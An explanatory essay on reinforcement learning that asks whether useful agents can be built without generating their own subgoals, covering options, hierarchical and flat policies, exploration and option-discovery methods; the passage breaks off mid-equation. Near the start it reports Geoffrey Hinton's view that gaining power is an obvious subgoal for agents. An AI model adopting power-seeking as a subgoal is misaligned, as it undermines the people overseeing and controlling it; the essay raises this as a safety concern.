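# Whether capable agents can be built without self-generated subgoals

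## What counts as a self-generated subgoal?

Someone flying from Britain to North America must first get to an airport. Reaching the airport is a subgoal, an intermediate state or result that someone aims at because it helps towards a further goal. AI researchers also use the term when describing the behaviour of agents, which are systems that choose actions in an environment over many steps. An agent with a long task can receive its subgoals from people, work them out for itself, or act without any explicit ones. A subgoal is self-generated if the agent produces it rather than receiving it from a designer, user or fixed program.

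The airport example comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he says that anyone who makes an AI agent has to give it the ability to create subgoals, and that gaining power is an obvious subgoal. If he is right about both, the ability that makes agents useful is also a source of danger, and it matters whether engineers can remove it and still have useful agents.

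Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also defend the claim that agents need this ability, using a more everyday example. They point out that driverless cars could never work as taxis if riders had to specify every action. The rider names a destination and the car does the rest, including swerves that leave no time to consult anyone. On their account, people still set most agents' end goals, while the agents are free to choose their subgoals and plans. The example shows that the user cannot supply every step, but it leaves open whether a designer could, or whether the car needs explicit subgoals at all.

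### Reinforcement learning in brief

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. For example, a robot arm might have to put a lid on a box. At each time step, the arm is in some state (the positions of the gripper, lid and box) and picks an action (a small movement of the gripper). The environment then returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps what the agent observes to its next action.

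Training adjusts the policy to maximise the return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a success 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. The value function v_π(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it keeps following policy π. In practice the agent has only a learned estimate of this function, but that still lets it judge a move long before the final outcome is known.

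The horizon of a task is the number of decisions between its start and its outcome. A reward is sparse if the success signal arrives rarely, often only when the whole task is done. When a task has both a long horizon and a sparse reward, random exploration can fail completely. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) let a simulated arm move at random for 75 million steps over 600,000 attempts at the lid task, and it never got the lid in place.

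That arm has an exploration problem. It has to collect useful experience, but it gets no reward to learn from until it succeeds. Suppose it succeeds after 125 movements. It then has a credit assignment problem, because only a few of those movements decided the result, and a single reward at the end does not show which ones.

### Options, hierarchical agents and flat agents

One old idea for long tasks is to let the agent choose among whole stretches of behaviour as well as single movements. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave this idea its standard form, the option. (Sutton's later OaK proposal builds an entire agent around options that it makes for itself.) An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

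- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π is the policy that picks actions while the option runs.
- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their example is opening a door. The initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, the policy has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination condition is met when the door is open. Once the agent selects the option, the policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the option either stops or continues with another action. When it stops, the agent selects again. A single basic action also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step, so the agent can mix single actions with longer options.

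In a hierarchical agent, a higher level picks subgoals or options and a lower level carries them out. In a flat agent, one policy picks every basic action, with no separate level for subgoals.

Some options, such as "move left for ten steps", have no subgoal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, uses the term "subgoal options" for options that have their own objective, such as having the lid in the gripper.

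A hierarchy also doesn't enlarge what an agent can do in principle. Sutton and colleagues observe that any policy over options determines an ordinary policy over basic actions, though that policy may have to keep track of which option is under way. If the agent sees the full state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, then some policy over basic actions alone is optimal. In that setting, subgoals cannot be necessary for competent behavior. They might still be necessary for finding a competent policy with a practical amount of experience and computation, and most of the real disagreement is about that.

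### Who supplies the subgoal?

The lid robot can have the subgoal "grasp the lid" without coming up with it. An engineer could write "reach, grasp, lift, place" into its program. Klissarov and colleagues describe two classic frameworks of this kind. In MAXQ, the designer lays out a hierarchy of subtasks and the agent learns how to do each one. In a hierarchy of abstract machines, the designer writes a partial program, which might specify that the agent carries an object to a door after picking it up but leave the agent to learn which object to pick. A user could also supply the subgoal by saying "get hold of the lid first". Or it could come from a fixed workflow, in which people write the sequence of steps and a language model only fills in each one.

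Subgoals are harder to classify when people write the rule for finding them but leave the subgoals themselves open. Some methods search an agent's experience for bottlenecks, such as the doorway between two rooms, and train an option to reach each one. These subgoals seem best counted as self-generated because, although people decided to look for bottlenecks, the agent's own experience determined which states they were. The same applies to a language model that writes "first get to the airport" when planning a trip. It learned from human text that travellers do this, but nobody supplied that step for this trip. Excluding every subgoal that depends on human choices or human data would leave almost no examples.

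### When is it used?

An agent may need subgoals to learn a task but not to perform it afterward. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) describes three methods that differ on this point. All three use goal-conditioned policies, which take a target state as an input and act to reach it.

HIQL uses a full hierarchy while the agent acts, with a high-level policy that keeps proposing subgoals and a low-level policy that pursues them. RIS (reinforcement learning with imagined subgoals) generates subgoals only during training, when a flat policy that is given only the final goal learns to imitate the actions that would suit the imagined subgoal. Only the flat policy is deployed. Zhou and Kao's own method, SAW, has no subgoal generator at any stage. It takes states that occurred a little later in recorded behaviour, gives more weight to those that bring the agent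 closer to the final goal, and trains a flat policy towards the actions that suit them. It measures this progress as V(w, g) − V(s, g), the difference between the estimated values of the candidate subgoal w and the current state s, given the final goal g.

A SAW agent is a good candidate for "no self-generated subgoals" if the concern is what a deployed agent will aim at. But it is poor evidence that subgoals play no part in competence, because they helped produce it before deployment.

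### Where does it exist?

HIQL's subgoals come from a separate module, so an engineer can log, block or replace them. A language-model agent may instead write its subgoals as text ("find the lid, then check that it fits"), which anyone can read. In both cases, the subgoals are easier to remove.

Subgoals can also exist only as activity inside a network, with no separate module that could be removed. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. The data contained no subgoal labels. The researchers could tell which location the expert was heading for by using a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. Using subgoal labels,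 they also trained one small adjustment to the network's middle layers for each subgoal. Switching these adjustments on in the right order steered the network through new combinations of subgoals and longer sequences than any in its training.

Some designs fall between these cases. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes a single flat model that takes the level of reasoning as an extra input and outputs both the next action and an intermediate subgoal. A flat model that generates subgoals poses no problem for Klissarov and colleagues, who hold that the learning algorithm makes a system hierarchical, whatever the shape of the network. But the shape matters when the question is whether subgoals can be removed, because it determines what there is to remove.

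Finally, a subgoal may exist only in an outside observer's description. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigated small grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model had to collect a key first, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best path, 75% went towards the key. Someone who saw only the pickups would report the subgoal "get the key" in both grids, although in the second the key served no further goal. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to attribute goals to agents, and they note that the field has no established method for doing so reliably. Failure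 is also ambiguous, since an agent may pursue a goal but be bad at reaching it.

### Subgoals and self-chosen goals

A subgoal serves some further goal. For example, someone flying to North America goes to the airport only because the trip requires it. A self-chosen goal is one that the agent picks and that serves no assigned task. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call agents built to choose such goals autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". An autotelic agent has to produce both parts of a goal itself. They define a goal as a pair (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact description of the goal and R_g is a function that measures progress towards it.

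Colas and colleagues distinguish this from curiosity. A curious agent computes its own training signal, called an intrinsic reward, for something like novelty or surprise, and it need not represent any goal. If the lid robot gets a reward for surprise, it may knock the lid over because it predicts the result badly. An autotelic version might set itself the target "lid upside down on the table", practise until it can do that, and then choose another target. Neither robot is pursuing a subgoal of closing the box, although what it learns may well help it close the box later.

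An agent can form subgoals without ever choosing an end goal of its own. Chai and Railton describe most current AI agents in roughly this way, but add that agency doesn't require end goals to be fixed, since people and other animals revise theirs.

### The lid and the box

Liu and colleagues' experiment is a good test of these distinctions because the paper's subtitle describes skills learned without "rewards, demonstrations, or subgoals". They gave the simulated arm a single goal state, with the lid neatly on the box. The arm first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts. Along the way it learned to move its gripper, then to nudge and slide the lid, then to pick it up and place it. It also flipped the lid over by punching it, and pushed the lid away from the box.

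No person supplied "grasp the lid", so the claim holds for designers and users. The arm's target was always the closed box while it collected experience. During training, however, the algorithm updated the policy on many goals, and performance fell when the researchers restricted it to the final one. The "single goal" of the title therefore describes only how the arm gathered data. The extra goals used in training are not quite subgoals, because the algorithm samples them at random rather than choosing them to lead to a closed box.

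It is harder to say where a subgoal might exist, because the system has no subgoal module and writes no text. The recordings show the arm reaching, then grasping, then placing, and it is natural to say "it is trying to get hold of the lid." But we can't tell from the recordings whether anything inside the network represents the grasp as a target, and Liu and colleagues say they lack a clear understanding of why the method works. Similarly, when the arm flipped the lid, its only goal input was the closed box, though the flip looks like play and so like a self-chosen goal.

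### What evidence would settle the question?

The obvious test is to compare two agents with the same tasks, data and computing budget, only one of which uses subgoals. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) separates the claimed benefits of hierarchy on locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks, and traces most of the observed benefit to better exploration. Simpler exploration techniques inspired by hierarchy performed competitively with the hierarchical agents. This is much better evidence for separability than a matched comparison showing only that hierarchy helps, because the study identified what hierarchy contributed and obtained it by other means. Evidence against separability would be a performance gap that remains with every such substitute, particularly one that widens as the horizon grows.

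A fair comparison of agents with and without subgoals has to count all the experience and computation each agent uses. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a task's structure can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly with a flat agent. A comparison that gives one agent a finished set of options, without counting what it took to discover them, will overstate the benefit of subgoals.

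Equal scores do not show that an agent can do without subgoals, because the supposedly subgoal-free agent may have formed subgoals internally. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested for internal plans in an agent that had no explicit model of its environment. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They first trained probes to read from the agent's activity, square by square, where it would next step and which way it would next push a box. As a control, they trained the same probes on the raw board to see whether the plan could be predicted without the agent's activity, and these probes did far worse. Next they tracked how the decoded plan formed and changed as the network computed. Then they altered the plan inside the network, and the agent followed the altered version.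 This intervention is the strongest evidence of the three, since information can be present in a network without influencing any action.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because this procedure tests only the concepts that researchers thought to look for, and a linear probe can miss what a network encodes non-linearly. Arghal and colleagues, for example, found that their model encoded its map of the grid non-linearly. A convincing case for separability would therefore need a flat agent that performs as well as a hierarchical one, and a failed search for subgoals in the flat agent using methods that did find them in a comparable agent known to have them.

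## Why would subgoals make a hard task easier?

Subgoals can turn one long search into several short ones. Suppose an agent can take 4 actions at each step, and only one sequence of 20 steps solves its task. There are 4^20 sequences of that length, about 1.1 trillion. If someone tells the agent which states the solution passes through after steps 5, 10 and 15, it can run four separate searches, each over 4^5 = 1,024 sequences, and try at most 4,096 in all. For a 40-step solution with a subgoal every 5 steps, that maximum would only double, while the number of full sequences would rise to about 10^24.

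Agents rarely start with the right subgoals. Suppose instead that the agent has 10 candidates at each of the three points and can't tell which is right until it reaches the final goal. A single search from the start finds routes to all 10 first candidates. The agent then has to search from each of those, from each of the 100 second candidates they lead to, and from each of the 1,000 third candidates. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 searches of 1,024 sequences, or about 1.1 million tries. This is nearly 280 times as many as with known subgoals, but about a millionth as many as with no subgoals.

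These figures fall if the agent records where it has searched. If the same 10 candidates come up at each point, whatever route the agent took, it needs only 31 searches (1 + 10 + 10 + 10). But a record helps a flat search too. On an open grid where the four actions are moves north, south, east and west, an agent can reach only 841 squares in 20 steps, so a search that skips squares it has already examined will examine at most 841. The trillion sequences are an obstacle only if most of them lead to different states.

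Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10^19 states. *Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) gave an early analysis of how much subgoals help in solving it. Korf calculated that a computer making a million twists per second would need 700,000 years on average to solve the cube by brute force. His program stored macros, fixed sequences of moves. Each macro puts one more piece in place and leaves the earlier pieces solved when it finishes. The number of macros is a sum over the subgoals, whereas the number of states is a product. For example, a puzzle with four subgoals and ten macros for each would need 40 macros to cover 10,000 states. Learning the whole set took about as long as finding one solution without it. The subgoals came from the description of the solved cube, so the program only had to discover how to reach them.

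*A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* presents an algorithm that breaks the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into subproblems on its own. The paper also proves that hierarchical planning can reduce an exponential search to a linear one, but under assumptions that would be hard to guarantee in general.

### Why a flat policy can still be optimal

None of this arithmetic shows that the best behaviour requires subgoals. Recall that some flat policy is optimal when the agent sees everything that affects what happens next (a fully observed Markov decision process). To see why, let q*(s, a) be the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

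q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) max_{a′} q*(s′, a′)

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′. Nothing on the right depends on how the agent got to s or on what subgoal it has. An agent that always picks the action with the highest q* therefore does as well as any agent can. Subgoals might help it find q* sooner, but they cannot raise it.

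Korf observed that "move one step closer to the goal" is a subgoal that an agent can pursue repeatedly without undoing its progress, but he wrote that nobody can recognise such states without a brute-force search or an exhaustive table. A perfect value function could replace that table. With one, an agent in the 20-step task would compare 4 actions at each step, for a total of 80 comparisons, far fewer than 4,096. But a good value function can be hard to find. Korf tried four plausible measures of progress on a smaller cube, such as the number of pieces already in place, and none had any positive correlation with the true distance to the solution. In practice, the case for subgoals therefore often depends on whether good ones are easier to find than a good value function.

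Partial observation complicates the argument, because what the agent sees now may not be enough to determine what it should do. A robot might pass the same junction on its way to fetch a key and on its way back to the door. It should turn left the first time and right the second, but its camera shows the same view both times, so a policy that sees only the current image can't get both turns right. The robot needs memory, though not necessarily of a subgoal. Holding the subgoal "get the key" would work, and so would one bit recording whether the robot has the key. A flat policy that takes the whole history as input can also match a hierarchical agent here, since the history contains all the information the hierarchical agent had.

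Limited computation is a stronger reason to want subgoals. An optimal flat policy may exist but be too big to store or require too much experience to learn.

### How much experience can subgoals save?

*Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives formulas for the number of samples an agent needs. For a flat policy the number grows as

N_flat ∝ |S||G||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

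where |S|, |G| and |A| are the numbers of states, goals and actions, and ε is the permitted error. For a hierarchy with |Ω| options that last n steps on average, it grows as

N_hierarchy ∝ |S||G||Ω| / ((1 − γⁿ)³ε²) + |S||Ω||A|n³ / ε²

The first term covers choosing among options, and the second covers learning to carry them out. The hierarchy helps because its higher level makes fewer decisions. With γ = 0.99 and options lasting n = 10 steps, 1/(1 − γ)³ is 1,000,000, while 1/(1 − γⁿ)³ is only about 1,140.

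A hierarchy needs more samples than a flat policy if it has too many options to choose from. With 1,000 states, 1,000 goals and 4 actions, and assuming the hidden constants are equal, a hierarchy with 50 options needs about 70 times fewer samples than the flat policy. The advantage disappears at roughly 3,500 options. With an option for every possible sequence of 10 actions, about a million in total, the hierarchy needs about 300 times more samples. Subgoals reduce the number of samples needed here by excluding most possible behaviour, which is only safe if the task doesn't require any of the excluded behaviour.

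Someone also has to choose the options. Nachum and colleagues point out that earlier theory in favour of hierarchy assumed the agent already had near-optimal ones. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by analysing an agent that must learn to solve subproblems while it learns which to attempt. The agent's designers still specify the subproblems, such as "reach the left door of this room".

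Learning both levels at once is awkward because the results of choosing a subproblem keep changing as the agent gets better at it. Jonsson and colleagues therefore require that, as the agent's policy for a subproblem approaches the best one, its estimates of where that subproblem leads and what reward it brings also approach the truth. Under these two conditions, on tasks with a single distant goal, the hierarchical algorithm's guarantee requires fewer samples than its flat counterpart's, by a factor equal to the number of high-level states. In a building of 100 rooms that all work the same way, that factor is 100.

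Part of this saving may have little to do with subgoals. The hierarchical learner knows in advance that the rooms work alike, so what it learns in one room applies to all of them. A flat learner with the same knowledge could also pool its data across rooms. The comparison is also between two upper bounds, so a better flat algorithm may exist.

Reuse also matters in other results. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) considers a ring of N states in which the agent must learn to reach every state. To encode all N tasks, a flat method stores on the order of N² numbers, while the hierarchy stores on the order of N log N. With 1,000 states, that is roughly a million numbers against 10,000. But if the agent has just one task, the flat method learns it in time proportional to N, and the hierarchy's advantage disappears.

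In theorem proving, reuse can produce an exponential gap. Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers*, compare two learners that imitate the same successful proofs. The hierarchical one proves a shared lemma once and reuses it, while the flat one sees the lemma's full proof written out at every use. If each of 20 lemmas uses the one below it twice, and the lowest of them uses a basic argument twice, the flat proof contains that argument 2^20 times, or about a million. For the flat learner, they prove that

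P(success) ≥ 1 − L(η + c·e^p)

L is the average number of steps in the written-out proofs, η is how often the teacher's next step falls outside a short list of likely ones, e is the learner's error in imitating the teacher, and c and p are constants. Copying makes L enormous, so the learner needs far more data to keep e small enough. The bound gives a sufficient amount of data, though, so the flat learner might need less. The flat learner also can't store a result and reuse it. Sonoda and colleagues say that a lemma takes effort to find and prove, so decomposition is worthwhile only if it saves at least that much effort elsewhere.

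### The combination lock

Some tasks need better exploration, even though they appear to need subgoals. The classic example is the combination lock, a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. Suppose there are 20 states with 2 actions in each. One action takes the agent to the next state and the other sends it back to the start. An agent acting at random must make 20 correct choices in a row, which happens about once in a million attempts.

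An agent that remembers what each action did, and always heads for one it hasn't tried, opens the lock in at most 230 steps. In the worst case, it tries all 20 wrong actions once. Trying the wrong action takes 1 step in the first state, 2 in the second, and so on up to 20, for a total of 210. The successful run takes another 20. No one had to suggest the tenth state as a halfway point, and the finished policy is just a list of 20 actions.

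Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* gives the general result for an environment with S states and A actions. An agent that usually takes the action it rates best, and sometimes acts at random, can need a number of explorations proportional to A^S, while better algorithms need a number proportional to only S²A or even SA. The lock is a deliberately hard case, and Liu and Brunskill (2018) show that random exploration can be enough in easier environments.

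An agent can explore systematically by being optimistic, which means treating anything unfamiliar as if it were excellent. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) turns this idea into an algorithm. The agent starts with a model in which every action in every state gives the maximum possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where the maximum rewards continue. It computes the best plan in this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action often enough in a given state, it replaces the invented reward and destination with what it observed, and plans again. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that when the agent follows its plan, either it will earn close to the best achievable reward or there is a good chance that the agent will learn something new. Because the amount to learn is limited, the agent comes close to optimal performance after a number of steps that is polynomial in the size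 of the problem.

A polynomial bound can still be very large. The proof allows for environments in which actions have random results, so it requires many trials of each action. With 20 states, a planning horizon of 20 steps and a permitted error of a tenth of the maximum reward, the formula requires about 4 trillion trials per action. The figure of 230 steps assumes that a single trial is enough to learn what an action does. The guarantee also requires the agent to recognise which state it is in. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, make the same assumption for their earlier algorithm, E3, and warn that this assumption may be impractical for some problems. They also do not address state spaces too large to list, which excludes most tasks that involve camera images or text.

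When R-MAX plans a route through eleven known states of the lock to try something new in the twelfth, an observer could fairly describe the twelfth state as its target, and no designer picked that state. But R-MAX takes this route because its model wrongly assigns the reward to the untried action, not because the action would help towards a further goal. R-MAX makes no separate decision to explore. E3 explicitly chooses between gathering information and using what it has, so a state it visits for information seems to be a self-generated subgoal in the full sense.

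The lock doesn't even require the kind of planning R-MAX does. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied simple reinforcement learning on tasks in which the agent must find a goal state. Earlier work had concluded that an agent with no prior knowledge could need exponential time unless the method was augmented. Koenig and Simmons proved that a small penalty for every action, or a change to the agent's starting values, is enough to avoid this. If all values start at zero and the agent loses a point for every action, the actions it has tried soon have lower values than those it hasn't. The agent therefore tends to try unfamiliar actions, without needing a model, a plan or a represented target. So an agent can explore efficiently without setting itself subgoals when the problem is small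 enough to store in a table.

### What subgoals cost

Finding good options can be harder than solving the task they are meant to speed up. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem for value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of its possible next states. On the 20-state lock, each pass spreads the reward's value one state further back, so the method needs 20 passes. Adding an option that runs from the tenth state to the end would cut this to 10. Jinnai and colleagues look for the smallest set of options that brings the number of passes below a chosen limit.

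They prove that this problem is NP-hard even when actions have no random effects, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Even for approximate answers, no efficient method can do much better in the general case than returning every candidate option. Their own approximation algorithms take more computation than solving the original problem, so an agent with one task would be better off solving it directly. Klissarov and colleagues argue that discovering a hierarchy can be worthwhile if the agent has many tasks that reuse it.

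The result concerns the best set of options in the worst case, and an agent may need only decent ones. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner offer some encouragement by showing that many standard planning problems are easy when the goal is a single fact, such as "block A is on block B". They use the same simple search to split larger goals into subgoals and to reach each one. Those problems are symbolic puzzles with known rules, so they are much easier to work with than a robot's camera feed.

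Subgoals can also interfere with each other. Korf calls a set of subgoals serializable if an agent can achieve them in some order without undoing any. The subgoals of placing each piece of a Rubik's Cube are not serializable, and every published solution he knew of temporarily disturbs pieces that are already in place. His macros restore those pieces before finishing, but this makes solutions longer. In the worst case, a solution's length is that of the shortest solution multiplied by the number of subgoals. Sometimes the interference comes from a poor choice of subgoals. If a planner has to stack A on B and B on C, and starts by putting A on B, it will have to take A off again. Korf notes that adding a subgoal for the bottom block removes the problem, because the planner then builds from the table up.

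A hierarchy can exclude the optimal solution. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose ready-made skill for opening doors fails when a door is stuck and needs an unusual push and jiggle. Jonsson and colleagues note that the best policy within a hierarchy usually differs from the best policy overall, and that researchers commonly accept this in return for faster learning.

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, look at a more specific danger. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, and many methods cut these into segments of some length H that is shorter than the task. Nidadala and Guthi accept that this has improved results on hard benchmarks, but they construct three small tasks in which it fails even with unlimited data:

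- The agent's first choice decides whether it gets a reward at the end, but every segment starts after that choice. Segments from good and bad runs look identical.
- A greedy action pays 1 point each time but triggers a large penalty after the segment ends. With H = 10 and a penalty of 100, the greedy policy collects 11 points within the shortened horizon and finishes on −89. A patient policy finishes on 0.
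- The first choice leads to one of two separate paths, but the agent's representation makes them look the same, and the segments leave out the final states that would tell them apart.

They call a problem H-sufficient if segments of length H contain enough information to identify the best policy. They argue that shortening is safe only if at least one of three conditions holds: policies with different total returns produce distinguishable segments, short-term return ranks policies in the same order as total return, or the data and the representation preserve every distinction that matters to the decision. The first condition isn't enough by itself for a learner that maximises short-term return. In the greedy example, the segments distinguish the policies, but the learner still picks the wrong one.

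Short segments are not always harmful, though. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimates from single steps, and Kearns and Singh note that it converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps visiting every state. It converges because each update includes the estimated value of the next state, which passes information about distant rewards back to earlier states. The three failures occur because the segments leave out a crucial step, part of the state, or what comes after them.

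Subgoals carry the same risk if they leave out something that matters later. A delivery robot whose subgoal is to reach a doorway as fast as possible may take a route that drains its battery and leaves it unable to complete the delivery. Adding "with at least half the battery left" to the subgoal would prevent this, but the designer or the robot would first have to work out that the rest of the trip needs the charge.

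## How do learning agents find their own subgoals?

Finding the best set of options can take more computation than solving the task itself, so practical methods use simpler rules to find promising subgoals. Different rules can pick out different subgoals from the same experience. We can compare them on a grid with two two-by-two rooms and a doorway square that connects their bottom rows. The agent moves one square at a time.

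### Bottlenecks

Some of the earliest methods look for bottlenecks, states that an agent must pass through to get from one well-connected region to another. *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards* (Machado and Bowling, 2016) lists several signals that researchers have used to find bottlenecks, such as how often the agent visits a state.

Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto's 2001 diverse density method compares successful runs with failed ones. Suppose the agent starts in the left room and the goal is the far corner of the right room. Squares near the start appear in both successful and failed runs. The doorway and the square just beyond it score highest because they appear in every successful run but few failed ones. If a state keeps scoring highly, the agent creates an option for it and trains the option's policy with a reward for reaching that state. People still set the score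 a state must reach and add a filter to exclude states close to the goal, which would otherwise score well because every successful run ends there.

This method finds no subgoals until the agent has succeeded a few times, so it would not have helped the simulated arm that never got the lid on the box in 600,000 random attempts.

Graph partitioning doesn't need any successes. The agent records each square as a node and each possible move between neighbouring squares as a link, then looks for a place where removing a few links would split the graph into two large parts. One common score for a split into parts A and B is the normalised cut:

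Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B)

Here cut(A, B) is the number of links between the parts, and vol(A) adds up the number of links at each square in A. Lower scores are better. Splitting the grid just to the right of the doorway removes one link and scores 1/11 + 1/9, or about 0.20. Splitting off the top-left corner removes two links and scores 2/2 + 2/18, or about 1.11. The first split scores lower, so the doorway beside it becomes the subgoal. The agent must already have visited both rooms, and it needs a list of distinct states, which an agent that sees only camera images doesn't have.

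### Directions in the state space

Doorways can be poor subgoals for an agent that is still exploring. In *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017) measured how many steps a random walk needs on average to get from one random square to another in a world of four connected rooms. Adding options that lead to doorways increased this average. An agent with these options keeps moving between rooms and seldom takes enough single steps in a row to reach a corner.

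Their alternative, the eigenoption, starts from the same graph but uses it to find long directions of travel. The first step is to write the graph as a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − A. The matrix A has a 1 for every pair of neighbouring squares and 0 elsewhere, and D records how many neighbours each square has. If u assigns a number to every square, then multiplying it by L compares each square with its neighbours:

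(Lu)(s) = Σ (u(s) − u(s′)), summed over the neighbours s′ of s

The next step is to find the eigenvectors, the assignments for which Lu = λu for some number λ. A small λ means that the values change slowly from one square to the next. The smallest possible λ is 0, which gives every square the same value and so says nothing about the layout. On the two-room grid the next smallest is about 0.19, and its eigenvector looks like this:

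| Left room | | Between | Right room | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.91 | wall | −0.91 | −1.00 |
| 0.91 | 0.64 | 0 (doorway) | −0.64 | −0.91 |

The values separate the two rooms, although nobody told the agent that there were rooms. (Machado and colleagues use a normalised version of L, which gives slightly different numbers but the same pattern.) Each eigenvector then supplies an intrinsic reward for moving from s to s′:

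r(s, s′) = u(s′) − u(s)

The agent learns one option that maximises this reward and another that maximises its negative. With the negated reward, an agent starting from the top-left corner earns 0.09, 0.26 and 0.64 on its way to the doorway, then 0.64, 0.26 and 0.09 on its way to the opposite corner. It stops there because any further move would lose reward. The subgoal is therefore the far corner, and the agent only passes through the doorway. In the four-room world, the fifth eigenoption was the first to end at a doorway.

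Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues vary over shorter distances and give shorter options. The agent needs a mixture of long and short options. When Machado and colleagues added eigenoptions one at a time, the first few slowed exploration, because one long option can undo dozens of single steps. With enough options, exploration became much faster than with basic actions alone.

Machado and Bowling's earlier version finds subgoals without the graph, by recording how the agent's features change from step to step and grouping the changes that tend to happen together. When an agent wanders out of a building, for example, the light, temperature and ground might all change at once, and these changes would become a single subgoal, roughly "be outside". The agent then learns an option for that subgoal, explores with that option, and looks for new groups of changes. On a ring of 4,096 positions, the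 options became more complex with each round and took the agent farther.

An Atari game has far too many states for anyone to write down its graph. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents an agent, Wayfarer, that trains a network to approximate the eigenvectors while it plays. A second network learns two options for each eigenvector, and a third learns from the game score when to use an option and when to use a basic action. The slowest changes on the screen, such as those of a countdown timer, may have nothing to do with the agent, so Lintunen and Machado also train the first network to work out from two screens which action the agent took after the first screen. This favours features the agent can influence.

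In the game *Private Eye*, collecting a gun takes about 600 correct basic actions in sequence. After 6% of its training, Wayfarer had a single option that reached the gun. On ten especially hard games, its median score was 0.69, where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference score. It never got a positive score in *Pitfall!*, but it beat two established flat agents overall. Halfway through the training budget, its median score was 2.51 times that of a version without options, and its mean score was 1.21 times as high.

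Wayfarer's use of its options also changed over time. In a run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often chose options just after finding a new room, then shifted to basic actions as the room became familiar. Lintunen and Machado interpret this as the agent using experience gathered with options to learn a finer policy over basic actions. If so, the options mostly helped the agent learn, and a finished agent might not need many of them.

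A subgoal that specifies every detail of a state is hard to reuse. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) argue in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* that such subgoals lead to more narrow options than the agent can handle. Their algorithm picks a few relevant features for each subgoal, so "have the key" could be a single subgoal wherever the agent is standing.

### Options learned from reward alone

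Bottleneck methods and eigenoptions both depend on someone's idea of what makes a state worth reaching. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the option-critic, which needs no such idea. People specify only the number of options, and the task reward trains each option's policy, its stopping rule, and the choice among options.

The system has no explicit subgoals, only places where an option tends to stop. In the four-room world, options came to stop more often near doorways, although nobody had programmed them to. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, an agent with two options used one for going up and the other for going down.

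The options tend to collapse. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two ways this happens. Either every option shrinks to a single action, or one option never stops and takes over the whole task. In both cases, the agent is in effect flat.

To see why reward doesn't prevent the first kind, suppose the agent arrives in state s′ while following option o, and β is the probability that the option stops there. The expected return is

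U(s′, o) = (1 − β)Q(s′, o) + βV(s′)

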